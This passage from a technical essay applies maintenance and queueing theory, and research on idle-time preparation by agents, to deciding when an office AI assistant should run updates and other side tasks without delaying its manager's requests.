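A software update doesn't quite fit these models, because it changes the assistant instead of returning it to an earlier condition. It can therefore be worthwhile even when the failure rate is constant. Suppose the old version crashes once every 100 hours on average, the new one once every 200, and each crash still causes five hours of outage. The new version then saves about 1.5 minutes of outage for every hour it runs, so it makes up for a 40-minute installation in about 27 hours. Putting the update off from three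 o'clock until six adds 4.5 minutes of expected outage.

Computer hardware can be worth replacing for similar reasons. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) observes that operators often replace computing units because newer ones do more work per watt, not because the old ones have worn out. A security patch is meant to prevent a break-in, but the assistant can seldom estimate well how likely one is. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch fixes, even three hours may be too long to wait.

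### Using a stop that happens anyway

An agent loses less working time to upkeep if it does the work during a stop that happens for some other reason. Engineers call this opportunistic maintenance. *From Market Signals to Maintenance Decisions* (Wang, Mieth and Aziz Ezzat, 2026) applies it to offshore wind farms. Grid operators sometimes curtail a wind farm, ordering it to reduce its output because power lines are congested or demand is low. Repairing a turbine that is already stopped loses no electricity.

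In their simplest model, a turbine could produce an amount P in a day, curtailment removes a share C of it, and maintenance would remove an amount G. Maintenance reduces revenue only if it removes more output than curtailment already does, so the lost revenue is the electricity price multiplied by G − CP, or zero if CP is larger than G.

The same subtraction works for the office assistant. Suppose the office mail server goes down for an hour, so the manager can't reach the assistant anyway. If the assistant has already downloaded its 40-minute update and starts installing it when the server goes down, the update adds no time to the outage. If the server is down for only 15 minutes, the manager can't reach the assistant for another 25 minutes.

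Wang and colleagues built a scheduling program that also considers weather, turbine health, electricity prices and crew availability. In a simulated 600-megawatt wind farm in the northeastern United States, it reduced annual maintenance costs by up to 10% compared with advanced schedules that ignored the grid. Periods of heavy curtailment typically lasted between 4 and 12 hours, long enough for the minor and medium repairs that make up most of the work.

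Upkeep that causes less downtime is also worth doing more often. In the clean-up example, if the assistant could always find a stop that reduced the extra outage from 30 minutes to six, the best interval between clean-ups would fall from 34 hours to about 14, and availability would rise to 98.6%.

Stops don't arrive on schedule, though, so the assistant also needs a rule for combining them with its planned time. *A Study on Opportunity-Based Age Replacement Models and Their Applications* (Wu, 2024) compares two such rules. Under "replacement first", the operator acts at the planned time or the next opportunity, whichever comes first. Under "replacement last", the operator waits for the later of the two. Wu's numerical examples suggest that waiting is better only in a few cases, where a failure does relatively little damage. The assistant might use replacement last for sorting its notes, but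 it shouldn't for a security patch, because a convenient stop may never come.

Taking an opportunity as soon as it arises can also be a mistake. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for starting maintenance as soon as the compensation for curtailment exceeds the repair cost, because a better opportunity may come a few days later.

Sometimes even a repair can wait. Federgruen and So (1989), in *Optimal Time to Repair a Broken Server*, studied a machine that serves customers one at a time and breaks down at random. Each repair has a fixed cost, the machine costs money to run, and waiting customers cost more as their number grows. They proved that, under mild conditions, the best policy is to start the repair once the number of waiting customers reaches a threshold. Similarly, if the assistant loses its connection to an archive that nobody is using, it can wait to restore the connection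 until somebody needs the archive. If waiting is expensive enough, however, the threshold falls to zero and the repair should start immediately.

### Restarting software before faults build up

Some programs get worse the longer they run. A program with a memory leak, for example, keeps reserving memory that it never releases. Engineers call this decline software ageing and the planned restart that clears it software rejuvenation.

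*Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) tested for ageing in applications written by a language model. Memory use grew consistently in every application during long runs. The researchers checked the trends with the Mann–Kendall test, which assesses whether a series of measurements keeps rising or falling. They call the evidence preliminary because a trend alone doesn't prove ageing. The finding matters for agents that run on code written by models, but the experiment didn't measure how much a restart would help.

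To measure both, De Melo and colleagues proposed a three-phase experiment, described in *On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack* (2024), a study of cloud software. The experimenters put the system under heavy load, leave it idle, and then restart it and keep watching. This helps to distinguish ageing from overload. The OpenStack researchers left out the idle phase because they wanted to track response time, which can't be measured when nobody is using the system. The office assistant can likewise check its memory use during an idle gap, but it will only notice that its answers have become slow when it has requests to answer.

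The estimate also depends on which outages the assistant counts. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) counts a system as unavailable only during restarts, even when it has become likely to fail. A system that never restarts therefore has an availability of 100%, so the method also sets a minimum level of reliability and finds the restart interval that gives the highest availability while meeting it. An assistant that recorded its planned restarts but not its crashes would wrongly conclude that it should never restart. The age-replacement formula avoids this error by counting both.

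### Preparing before the question comes

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a language model gains by thinking about material before anyone asks a question about it. Many requests combine a context the model already has, such as a folder of documents, with a question about it. Normally the model does all its reasoning after the question arrives. With sleep-time compute, it reads the context beforehand, guesses what the user might ask, draws inferences and writes a new version of the context that includes them. The model then uses this version to answer the question, which takes less reasoning at that point.

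Lin and colleagues tested the method on school-level word problems and on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, each split into a context and a question. When the models had little computation for answering, preparation let them reach the same accuracy with about one-fifth as much computation. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems, with similar computation per answer. But five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

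When the models had plenty of computation available at answering time, they did slightly better on the word problems without preparation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the extra notes were distracting. In a test on software projects, preparation saved about a third of the computation at answering time when little was available, but the prepared agent again did worse when there was plenty. It had explored more files and tended to edit too many. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are old as of late 2026, so the exact savings may not hold for current models.

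The fivefold saving does not include the cost of preparing. To include it, Lin and colleagues gave the models several questions about the same context. They assumed that a token costs ten times as much while the user is waiting, because fast answers need more expensive computing. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. The method was less favourable with fewer questions.

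A simple inequality shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose preparation uses s tokens, an answer needs B tokens without it and b tokens with it, and the agent expects n questions. Let w be how many times more a token costs while the user waits. Preparation pays off when

s < w·n·(B − b).

Suppose reading last year's reports takes the office assistant 20,000 tokens and saves it 5,000 on each question about them. With w at 10, the reading breaks even if there is a 40% chance of a single question. If a token uses the same amount of the office's allowance whenever the assistant spends it, w is 1 and the assistant needs to expect four questions to break even.

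Preparation also works better when the question is easier to guess. Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate how likely each question was, given its context, then sorted the questions into five groups by likelihood. Preparing helped more in the more predictable groups. A manager who has just booked a budget meeting will probably want the budget figures, while a folder of old contracts could prompt almost any question.

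### Choosing what to prepare

In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built ProAct, an agent that decides what to prepare during idle time. It uses the conversation so far and its memory of the user to predict a few things the user may need. It then scores each one out of 100 for relevance, timeliness, how much information is missing, and how much the work would add to what it already has. If the average is at least 60, ProAct looks for the information. In one example, a user has just scheduled a project review. Slides for the review score 90, so ProAct prepares them, while an agenda scores 54 because earlier templates mostly cover it.

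Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 simulated conversations with users who had a planned series of needs. ProAct needed 14.8% fewer turns to cover all the essential needs than an agent that only responded to requests, and users had to ask 11.7% fewer questions. The proportion of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%.

Most of the benefit came from predicting the user's needs. A version of the agent that searched during idle time without predictions used about 70,000 extra tokens per conversation but reduced turns by only 0.9%. An agent that collects data just because it is idle will probably gain little. Another system, ProactiveAgent, proposed something on about 70% of turns but anticipated only 32 of the 1,572 predictable needs, compared with 703 for ProAct.

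ProAct's predictions were good, but it used about 112,000 extra tokens per conversation to spare the user roughly one question. A busy manager might think this worthwhile, but it could quickly use up a small token allowance. More searching brought diminishing returns. When Hu and colleagues raised the search budget from 4 to 16, the share of predictable needs that ProAct anticipated rose from 25% to 43%. Token use kept rising, but the number of turns and questions levelled off or fluctuated. Once the agent had covered the main needs, further searches tended to find things that mattered less.

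These results probably overstate the benefit of preparation. Hu and colleagues designed the conversations so that some needs followed predictably from earlier ones, and a language model judged the answers. Even so, ProAct missed more than half of the predictable needs. A real manager's needs may be harder to predict, because the manager may change the subject after a phone call the assistant doesn't know about.

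### When preparation does harm

Preparing for the wrong request wastes work, and preparation can also make the answer worse. In one of Hu and colleagues' conversations, a user was deciding which museum objects to conserve first. The agent that only responded to requests met all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct met 7. Hu and colleagues explain that prepared material can take up room needed for the question or steer the conversation elsewhere. In three of the 40 subject areas, including negotiation and school transport, ProAct took longer on average to cover the essential needs.

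A wrong guess can also become a false fact in the agent's notes. *IdleSpec* (2026) studies a shorter kind of idle time, when an agent waits for a tool such as a web search or a program to return a result. It tested sleep-time compute in this setting with three models. Average accuracy hardly changed for two of them but fell from 33.2% to 29.4% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

The model was asked which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. The correct answer is France. While waiting for search results, the model wrote a note about where the club was and concluded that the answer was England. It then submitted this answer without looking up the World Cup. In another case, its notes replaced a correct date of birth with an invented one.

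The method may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had adapted it from mathematics problems, although changing the wording of the instructions made little difference in a separate check. The poor results are also consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding about predictability, since half of a mathematics problem gives strong clues about the other half, while an agent can't know what a web search will find.

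In *IdleSpec*, the agent drafts plans for possible next steps while a tool is running, instead of drawing conclusions. Some plans are for the case where the tool returns something useful, and others are for the case where it fails. When the result arrives, the agent stops drafting, discards any unfinished plan and treats the others as suggestions. Average accuracy rose from 33.2% to 40.0% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 50.5% to 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, the agent's medal rate rose from 36.4% to 45.5%, but that is only two more competitions, from a single run of each.

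It was important that the agent could ignore its plans. In one test with the smaller model, accuracy was 65.3% when the plans were suggestions and 57.3% when the agent had to follow them. An office assistant can likewise label its drafts as guesses and keep them separate from its record of facts. If it has prepared a comparison with last year's sales and the manager asks about costs, it should set the comparison aside.

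### Predicting what and predicting when

Sleep-time compute and ProAct depend on predicting what the user will ask, but neither tries to predict when. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an idle period may last for the moments between a user's messages or for days, and leave this to future work. Hu and colleagues measure turns, questions, accuracy and coverage, but not how long a user waits if a request arrives while the agent is still preparing.

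The agents in *IdleSpec* don't know how long their idle time will last either, but they can stop at any moment and lose only an unfinished draft, so they cause little delay. Very short waits, however, leave no time for anything useful. Planning during the wait brought no improvement on tasks where more than three-quarters of tool calls finished faster than a single step of reasoning, but it raised accuracy by six or seven percentage points on tasks with longer waits.

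The office assistant needs both predictions to estimate the value of a draft. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the manager's next request will be for the sales comparison, and a 75% chance that the request will come after the draft is finished. If the two are independent, there is a 30% chance that the manager will ask for the comparison next and the draft will be ready. The assistant should use the 30% figure when it compares the draft with other side tasks.

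The software update is useful whatever the manager asks next, so the assistant only has to estimate how likely the manager is to write during the 40-minute installation and how long the manager would then have to wait.

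## Working out how much delay the task causes

A request that arrives in the first minute of the update waits almost 40 minutes, and one that arrives in the last minute hardly waits. Often no request arrives until the update is over. The expected extra wait is the average over these cases, weighted by how likely each is.

### One task that can't be interrupted

Suppose the assistant is idle and starts a task that lasts S hours and can't be interrupted. Requests arrive at a constant rate λ, so the chance that none has come after t hours is e^(−λt). If the first request comes t hours into the task, it waits for the remaining S − t hours. Averaging over the possible arrival times gives an expected extra wait of

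∫₀ˢ (S − t) λe^(−λt) dt = S − (1 − e^(−λS))/λ.

The term after the minus sign is the average time the task runs before either a request arrives or the task ends. Nobody is waiting during that time, so the rest of S is the average wait.

In the office, S is 40 minutes and λ is 0.5 per hour. The chance that the manager writes before the update is over is 1 − e^(−1/3), or 28%. The expected extra wait is 6.0 minutes. Most of the time the manager would notice no delay, but a manager who writes during the update waits 21 minutes on average.

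When λS is small, the expected extra wait is close to λS²/2, because the chance of a clash is about λS and a request that comes at a random point in the task waits for half the task on average. A longer task therefore makes a clash more likely and also makes the resulting wait longer. An 80-minute update would cause an expected wait of 21.6 minutes, nearly four times as much as the 40-minute one.

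Shorter stretches help for the same reason. If the installer allows breaks, the assistant could install the update in four 10-minute pieces and answer the manager between them, which would cut the expected extra wait to 1.4 minutes. The chance of a clash is still 28%, but the manager waits only for the current piece to end, which takes about five minutes on average.

The request rate matters just as much. If the manager writes only once every 50 hours at night, λ is 0.02, and running the whole update in one piece causes an expected wait of about 16 seconds.

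These figures assume that the assistant is ready as soon as the task ends. Levy and Kleinrock (1986), in *A Queue with Starter and a Queue with Vacations*, also studied a server that switches off when idle and needs time to start up again. When requests are rare, almost all of them wait for the whole start-up. Suppose the update clears the manager's documents from the assistant's working memory, and loading them again takes a minute. At night, that minute would delay the next request almost four times as much as the update itself. The assistant can avoid this by reloading the documents as the last step of the update, which adds less than a second to the expected wait.

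### Whether to start now or later

To compare the delay with the benefit, the assistant needs a price for waiting. Let c be the cost of one hour of the manager's waiting, which the manager is better placed to set than the assistant, and let B be the value of the finished task. The assistant should consider starting only if

B > c·[S − (1 − e^(−λS))/λ].

For example, the update from the previous section halves the rate of five-hour crashes, from one every 100 hours to one every 200. If only downtime counts, it makes up for its 40-minute installation in about 27 hours. But one five-hour outage is much worse for the manager than seven or eight separate 40-minute outages. At the daytime request rate, a five-hour outage causes an expected extra wait of 3.2 hours, about 32 times the 6.0 minutes caused by installing the update. By preventing some of these long outages, the update saves the manager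 about 0.95 minutes of waiting for every hour it runs, so it makes up for the 6.0 minutes in a little over six hours of daytime use.

If requests arrive at a constant rate, postponing a worthwhile update only leaves the assistant without the new version for longer. Suppose the assistant stays free for half an hour first. If no request comes, the chance of one in the next 40 minutes is the same as before, so the expected extra wait is still 6.0 minutes. If a request does come, the assistant answers it at once, but it still has to install the update, which may delay the next request instead.

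Deferral pays when a quieter time is coming. If the assistant loses a benefit worth b for every hour it puts the task off, it should wait h hours when

c·(expected wait now − expected wait later) > b·h.

Installing the update at night instead of during the day saves 5.7 minutes of expected waiting, and each daytime hour with the old version loses 0.95 minutes. The assistant should therefore wait if the quiet period starts within about six hours. If the manager leaves at six in the evening, the assistant should wait if it is three in the afternoon, but install the update straight away if it is nine in the morning. This assumes that the assistant knows both request rates, which it has to estimate from the manager's past behaviour.

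### Side tasks that fill every idle moment

An assistant usually has more than one side task it could do. Hu and colleagues, whose agent ProAct prepares for likely requests, argue that agents should treat the time between a user's messages as an opportunity. An assistant that took this advice to the extreme would start another side task whenever it finished one and found no request waiting.

Levy and Yechiali analysed this situation in *Utilization of Idle Time in an M/G/1 Queueing System* (1975). An M/G/1 queue has one server, requests that arrive at random at a constant rate, and jobs whose lengths can follow any distribution. When the server runs out of requests, it takes what queueing theorists call a vacation, which it may spend entirely on other work. In one of the paper's two models, a server that returns to an empty queue immediately takes another vacation.

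*A Simple Derivation of the Waiting Time Distribution* (Zijlstra, 1982) arrives at the same model from a factory problem. Workers assembled vacuum cleaners and placed them in front of an automatic lift, which carried them one at a time to another floor. The lift never stopped, so it made empty trips when no vacuum cleaners were waiting. If one arrived just after the lift had left empty, it waited almost a full trip. On average, the empty trips added half a trip to the wait.

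If V is the length of a side task, the mean extra wait per request is

E[V²]/(2E[V]),

where E stands for the average. If every side task takes 40 minutes, this comes to 20 minutes, and if every one takes 10 minutes, it comes to five. The square appears because a request is more likely to arrive during a long task than during a short one. A task of length V takes up time in proportion to V, and a request that arrives during it has V/2 left to wait on average. Multiplying the two gives V²/2, and dividing by E[V] turns the result into an average over all the time spent on side tasks.

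The request rate doesn't appear in this formula, so an assistant that fills every idle moment with 40-minute tasks keeps requests waiting an extra 20 minutes at night as well. A single update at night adds only about 16 seconds to the expected wait, but the assistant starts about 75 such tasks, on average, before a request arrives, and together they add 20 minutes. An assistant that approves each task by the start rule could easily overlook this total. If all 75 tasks are worth more than the waiting they cause, the assistant should do them all. But an assistant that has updated itself and tidied its notes is unlikely to have 70 more tasks of much value.

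### The length and variability of tasks

The average length of a side task isn't enough to predict the delay. With fixed lengths, the extra wait is half the mean. With exponentially distributed lengths, where the time left doesn't depend on how long the task has already run, it is the whole mean. Side tasks that take 40 minutes on average then delay requests by 40 minutes instead of 20. In general, the mean extra wait is

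(E[V]/2)(1 + C²),

where C is the standard deviation of the task lengths divided by their mean.

Suppose nine side tasks in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55. The average task takes 10 minutes, but a request that arrives during a side task waits an average of 16 minutes, more than three times as long as it would if every task took 10. This is because long tasks take up more than half of all side-task time, so the request is most likely to arrive during one of them.

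Real agents have such rare long tasks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of records from a coding agent with 35,037 sessions. When a session's history grows too long, the agent summarises it, a form of upkeep called context compaction. The 3,170 compactions took 156 seconds on average. Of these, 95% took no more than 161 seconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 775. As a rough model, suppose that 99 compactions in 100 take 150 seconds and one takes 775. A request that arrives during a compaction then waits 91 seconds on average, about a sixth longer than the 78 seconds it would wait if every compaction took the average 156 seconds.

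Idle gaps can be short when a person works closely with an agent. In the same records, most lasted between one and ten minutes, although some ended with a result from another program rather than a message from the user. If the average gap is five minutes and the agent starts a 156-second compaction in one, the chance of a clash is 41% and the expected extra wait is 34 seconds. For the office's 40-minute update, the expected wait would be 35 minutes.

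An assistant can keep its side tasks short without doing less side work overall. Scholl and Kleinrock (1983), in *On the M/G/1 Queue with Rest Periods*, point out that the share of time a server spends on requests doesn't depend on how long its rest periods are. This share, ρ, is the request rate multiplied by the average time a request takes. If each of the manager's requests takes half an hour, ρ is 0.25. An assistant that is never idle then spends the other 75% of its time on side tasks, whether it does them in 10-minute or 40-minute stretches.

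What limits the division is the cost of starting each stretch, such as loading files and saving the state of the work. Levy and Yechiali found the best average length for some special cases with costs of this sort. For stretches of equal length v, the calculation is short. Requests arrive λ times an hour and each waits an extra v/2, so waiting costs λcv/2 per hour. The assistant starts (1 − ρ)/v stretches per hour, each at a cost K. The sum is smallest when

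v = √(2K(1 − ρ)/(λc)).

If each start is as bad as making the manager wait one minute, the best length is about 13 minutes during the day. At night, when requests are 25 times rarer, it rises to 77 minutes.

### One side task per idle period

In Levy and Yechiali's other model, a server that returns to an empty queue stays there and waits for the next request. An assistant that follows this policy does one side task after finishing its requests and is then free until the manager writes. Let P₀ be the chance that no request arrives during the task. When the assistant isn't working on requests, it is on a side task for a share λE[V]/(P₀ + λE[V]) of the time and is free for the rest. Since a free assistant causes no extra wait, the mean extra wait is

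λE[V²] / (2(P₀ + λE[V])).

For tasks of fixed length, P₀ is e^(−λV). The table compares the two policies when a request arrives every two hours by day and every 50 hours at night.

| Length of side tasks | One per idle period, day | One per idle period, night | Back to back, day or night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 25 seconds | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Always 40 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 16 seconds | 20 minutes |
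| 40 minutes on average, exponential | 12.3 minutes | 32 seconds | 40 minutes |

The daytime figure for 40-minute tasks is slightly above the 6.0 minutes calculated earlier because it is an average over all requests, while the earlier figure is for the first request after the task starts.

*Waiting Time Analysis of M^X/G/1 Queues with/without Vacations* (Kawasaki, Takagi and colleagues, 2000) compared both policies with a server that takes no vacations, for requests that arrive in batches. When requests were rare, one vacation per idle period made almost no difference to the wait, but repeated vacations still lengthened it. At very heavy load, both policies gave waits close to those without vacations, because requests then wait so long for one another that a fixed extra delay is a small part of the total.

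If the assistant does only one task, it may stand idle for two days with useful work left to do. A better policy for the office would be for the assistant to continue as long as tasks pass the start rule. The delay then lies between the figures in the two columns.

### Adding the extra wait to the ordinary wait

Even an assistant with no side tasks makes people wait when a request arrives while it is working on another. If the manager's requests take exactly half an hour each, this wait averages five minutes. Back-to-back 40-minute side tasks add 20 minutes, bringing the average to 25.

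The wait has the same distribution, not just the same average, as the sum of two independent random quantities: the wait in the same queue without side tasks, and the time left in a side task at a random moment. Queueing theorists call this result stochastic decomposition. Scholl and Kleinrock saw it in their formulas but could not prove it directly. *A Note on the M/G/1 Queue with Server Vacations* (Zijlstra and Fuhrmann, 1984) gave short intuitive arguments for it, and Levy and Kleinrock proved it by comparing two servers that receive the same requests, one with side tasks and one without.

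The server without vacations alternates between busy and idle spells. If a side task delays the first request in a busy spell by 15 minutes, every later request in that spell also starts 15 minutes late, because the server has no gap in which to catch up. The extra delay shrinks only when the server would otherwise have been idle, so it depends on the side tasks and earlier idle time, not on how long the present requests take. The assistant can therefore work out the effect of back-to-back side tasks from their lengths alone, without knowing how long the manager's next request will take.

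An exercise in KTH's course *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems* describes a server that receives a request every ten minutes on average and needs three minutes for each. Without maintenance, the average wait is one minute. When the server fills its idle time with maintenance periods of exactly one minute, the formula adds half a minute, bringing the average wait to 1.5 minutes.

Fuhrmann and Cooper (1985), in *Stochastic Decompositions in the M/G/1 Queue with Generalized Vacations*, showed that this kind of decomposition holds for a very general class of queues whose server is sometimes away, or on "vacation". Boon, Adan and Boxma (2009), in *A Polling Model with Multiple Priority Levels*, list the conditions. Requests must arrive randomly at a constant average rate, and the time each one takes must be independent of the arrivals, the other requests and the vacations before it.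 The server must eventually handle every request, finish each one it starts, and choose their order without regard to how long they take. The rules for starting and ending vacations must not depend on future arrivals.

Several of these conditions don't hold in an office. Managers send requests in bursts, and a manager who has waited too long may do the job without the assistant, so some requests never reach the front of the queue. Zijlstra notes that his argument fails for systems that turn requests away when they are full, because the extra delay then changes which requests get in. An assistant might also answer short questions first. It should break the condition about anticipation when it can. If the calendar shows that the manager is in a meeting until four, the assistant can fit a side task in before then and cause less delay than the formula predicts.

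### Requests that queue behind the delayed one

The start rule counts only the first request's wait, but the task can delay later requests too. Suppose the update runs from 2:00 to 2:40, and the manager sends requests at 2:10, 2:30 and 2:55 that take ten minutes each. Without the update, the assistant would start each request as soon as it arrived. With the update, the first request starts at 2:40, 30 minutes late, and the second at 2:50, 20 minutes late. The third starts at 3:00, five minutes late, even though it arrived 15 minutes after the update finished. In total, the update causes 55 minutes of waiting.

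Levy and Kleinrock's argument makes it possible to calculate the average. The total extra wait of all the requests that one task delays is

λS²/(2(1 − ρ)).

With half-hour requests, the 40-minute update causes 8.9 minutes of expected waiting instead of 6.0. If requests arrived just as often but kept the assistant busy 75% of the time, the figure would be 26.7 minutes. A busy assistant therefore needs a better reason to start a side task, even when its inbox is empty. However, a manager waiting for two answers at once may not suffer twice as much as one waiting for a single answer, so the 8.9-minute figure fits an office where different people send the requests.

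The assistant can lengthen the delay by starting side tasks before it has caught up. In what queueing theorists call gated service, a server handles only the requests that were waiting when it returned from a vacation, then leaves again even if new ones have arrived. An assistant would do this if it read its inbox once, answered everything in it and went back to tidying its notes without looking again. *The Gated-Service M/GI/1 Queue with Single Vacations* (Takine, 2026) gives formulas for gated service with single and with repeated vacations, and shows that repeated vacations always produce a longer average queue. Under repeated vacations, gated service adds ρE[V]/(1 − ρ) to the mean delay. For half-hour requests and 40-minute side tasks, this is 13 minutes on top of the 20, which the assistant could avoid by checking its inbox before each side task.

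In *Queues with Random Back-Offs*, Bouman, Borst and colleagues (2013) studied servers that may take a break after any request, with a probability that depends on how many requests are waiting. Their examples come from wireless networks, where devices pause before transmitting. If the probability of a break falls faster than 1/n as the number of waiting requests, n, grows, the effect of the breaks disappears under heavy load. If it falls more slowly, delays can grow by an order of magnitude. An assistant that sometimes puts an urgent side task ahead of a request should therefore become much less willing to do so as requests pile up.

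A side task can also delay requests in a service that several programs share. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* tested a service that converts text into a numerical form for searching. Short search queries took 5.6 milliseconds on average when nothing else was using the service. When it also had to process long documents from the same queue, at 106,000 tokens per second, the queries took 40 milliseconds. At 128,000 tokens per second they took 200 milliseconds, although the service never stopped working. Increasing the background load by about a fifth had made the queries take five times as long. Indexing documents is a typical side task, and an agent that measures the delay from a little of this work can't safely assume that slightly more will add only slightly more delay.

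### When cost isn't proportional to time

So far every minute of waiting has counted the same. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used AI agents daily about waits of 15 seconds to several minutes. Eleven of them switched to other work while waiting, and seven turned to their phones or social media. These activities often held their attention longer than they intended. Those who stayed to watch often felt they were wasting time. Participants found it very hard to predict how long an agent would take, and one said it might be "within five seconds, or like an hour".

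The sample is small, and these people were waiting for agents to finish work they had asked for. A manager who finds the assistant busy with something else has even less information, so the same problems seem likely to arise. If even a short interruption makes the manager lose some concentration, the assistant has to count clashes as well as minutes of waiting. Suppose each clash is equivalent to ten minutes of delay on top of the wait itself. The 40-minute update then causes the equivalent of 8.8 minutes of delay on average, and four 10-minute pieces cause 4.3. Dividing the task halves the delay instead of cutting it to a quarter, because it doesn't make a clash any less likely.

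A deadline, by contrast, makes short stretches more valuable. If the manager needs the assistant to start within 15 minutes, the undivided update has a 19% chance of making it start too late. Dividing the update into four 10-minute pieces removes that chance, as long as no other request is in the way. If the harm grows with the square of the wait, so that a wait twice as long is four times as bad, the same division cuts the expected harm by a factor of 17. To choose between these cases, the assistant has to know whether the manager minds being interrupted or being late, which it can't learn from its own timings.

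The order in which the assistant clears a backlog also matters. Scholl and Kleinrock showed that answering requests in random order, rather than in order of arrival, leaves the average wait unchanged, provided that the choice ignores how long each request takes. But some requests are answered sooner and others wait much longer, so the average of the squared wait rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ/2), an increase of 14% at ρ = 0.25 and 60% at ρ = 0.75.

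### Rare emergencies

Suppose one kind of request, such as an instruction to stop a payment to a fraudster, is 500 times rarer than the others, but each minute of delay does 500 times as much harm. In the office it would arrive about once every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it comes during a given 40-minute update is about one in 1,500. The expected extra wait for it is only 0.8 seconds, but that does as much harm as 6.7 minutes of ordinary waiting. Including it roughly doubles the expected harm from the update, from the equivalent of 6.0 minutes of ordinary waiting to 12.6.

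An assistant could install updates for years without encountering such an emergency. If it estimated the harm from delay using only its own experience, it would probably leave emergencies out and arrive at half the true figure. The estimate is also very sensitive to the two large numbers. If emergencies were five times as common as the manager believed, they would add 33 minutes instead of 6.7. Nobody can determine such a figure from a few months of office records, so the manager has to judge which emergencies are plausible and how bad a delay would be.

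Ordinary requests become rare when the manager goes home, but emergencies such as a fraud or a burst pipe may be just as likely at two in the morning. If so, the delay from a night-time update counts as 6.9 minutes instead of 16 seconds. Waiting until night still saves 5.7 minutes, so the choice of time doesn't change. But being able to interrupt the update remains valuable at night, when the assistant might otherwise assume that nobody needs it. Splitting the update into four 10-minute pieces would reduce the emergency part of the delay from 6.7 minutes to 1.7, by day or by night.

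## Choosing when to start from the principal's past behaviour

The office assistant has to estimate the request rate from the manager's past messages. It can keep revising the estimate while it is idle, because each minute without a request is weak evidence that the manager is busy with something else.

### Learning from silence

Suppose the assistant is unsure of λ but thinks some values more likely than others. A convenient way to describe this belief is a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters. Roughly speaking, α is the number of requests the assistant has seen and β is the number of hours it took to see them, so its best estimate of the rate is α/β. After t hours of silence, the hazard is

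α/(β + t).

The silence adds t hours of observation and no requests. It counts most heavily against high rates, which make a long silence unlikely.

If α is 2 and β is 4 hours, the hazard starts at half a request per hour. It falls to 0.33 after two hours of silence and to 0.25 after four. The chance that the manager writes during an update of length S is

1 − [(β + t)/(β + t + S)]^α.

For the 40-minute update, the chance falls from 27% to 19% and then to 15%. An assistant with more experience learns less from the same period of silence. If α is 50 and β is 100, the chance is 28% at the start and is still 28% two hours later.

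A falling hazard is a reason to hold back the update when the gaps between the manager's requests differ in kind, for example when some are pauses in a conversation and others are afternoons at a client's office. An assistant that has heard nothing for an hour is then probably in one of the long gaps and can start the update. If the manager instead writes at one steady rate that the assistant hasn't learned yet, holding back gains nothing on average, just as with a known rate. A long silence would lower the assistant's estimate of the rate, but an early request would raise it.

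### Routine, presence and the calendar

The formula can be badly wrong because it doesn't account for the time of day. At half past eight in the morning, after 14 hours of silence, it gives a 7% chance of a request in the next 40 minutes. But if the manager starts work at nine every weekday and writes straight away, an update that starts now will almost certainly still be running when the request arrives. A request is becoming more likely even though the silence is getting longer, so the assistant should compare this gap with earlier ones at the same time of day.

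*Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002) describes Priorities, an email system built by Microsoft researchers that forwarded urgent messages to a mobile device when the user was away from the desk. It logged typing, mouse movements and sounds near the computer, and used the log to estimate the probability that the user would return by a given time. The estimate took into account how long the user had been away, the time of day, the day of the week and the calendar. For one user who had been away for a few minutes one afternoon, it estimated a 90% probability of return within six minutes. When a long absence was likely, Priorities could forward an urgent message at once instead of waiting for a fixed period.

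Several weeks of logging were enough for useful forecasts, but a narrow comparison, such as Tuesday lunchtimes without a meeting, might still have few past cases. When it did, Priorities broadened the comparison to include more cases, then narrowed it again as the log grew.

Its successor, Coordinate, collected data from several devices and also predicted whether the user would attend the meetings in their calendar. Horvitz and colleagues tested these predictions on one person's 659 appointments over six months, of which the person had attended only 64%. After training on the first 559, the model correctly predicted attendance for 92% of the last 100. It also predicted how interruptible the person would be (low, medium or high) and was right for 81%. These are good results, but they come from one calendar, and only the research team had used the system.

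Coordinate makes one forecast assuming the user attends a meeting and another assuming the user doesn't, then weights them by the chance of attendance. The office assistant can do the same. Suppose the chance that the manager writes in the next 40 minutes is 2% if the manager is in a meeting and 28% if the manager skipped it. If the manager attends 64% of meetings, the overall chance is 11%. If the assistant has reason to put attendance at 95% for this meeting, the overall chance is 3%.

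A single fact about the principal's current situation should sometimes override a prediction based on past behaviour. *Learning Time Based Presence Probabilities* (2011) uses the time and weekday to estimate how likely a person is to be away from home, but sets this estimate aside if GPS shows that the person is too far away to drive home within the forecast period. Similarly, an assistant that knows the manager is on a flight without an internet connection doesn't need data on past behaviour to predict that the manager won't send it a request during the flight.

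A manager's presence at the desk only roughly predicts when they will need the assistant, though, because they may need nothing while there and write three times from a taxi. The assistant's record of past requests is more direct evidence, and the calendar is most useful for absences that the record can't predict.

### Detecting idle time

Storage engineers have long had a similar problem, because disks need upkeep and spend much of their time idle. *Idleness is Not Sloth* (Golding, Bosch and colleagues, 1995) classifies algorithms for detecting idle time, proposes measures for comparing them and tests several predictors. The work it lists as suitable for idle time resembles an agent's side tasks, and includes making necessary repairs that can wait and reading data that a user will probably want next.

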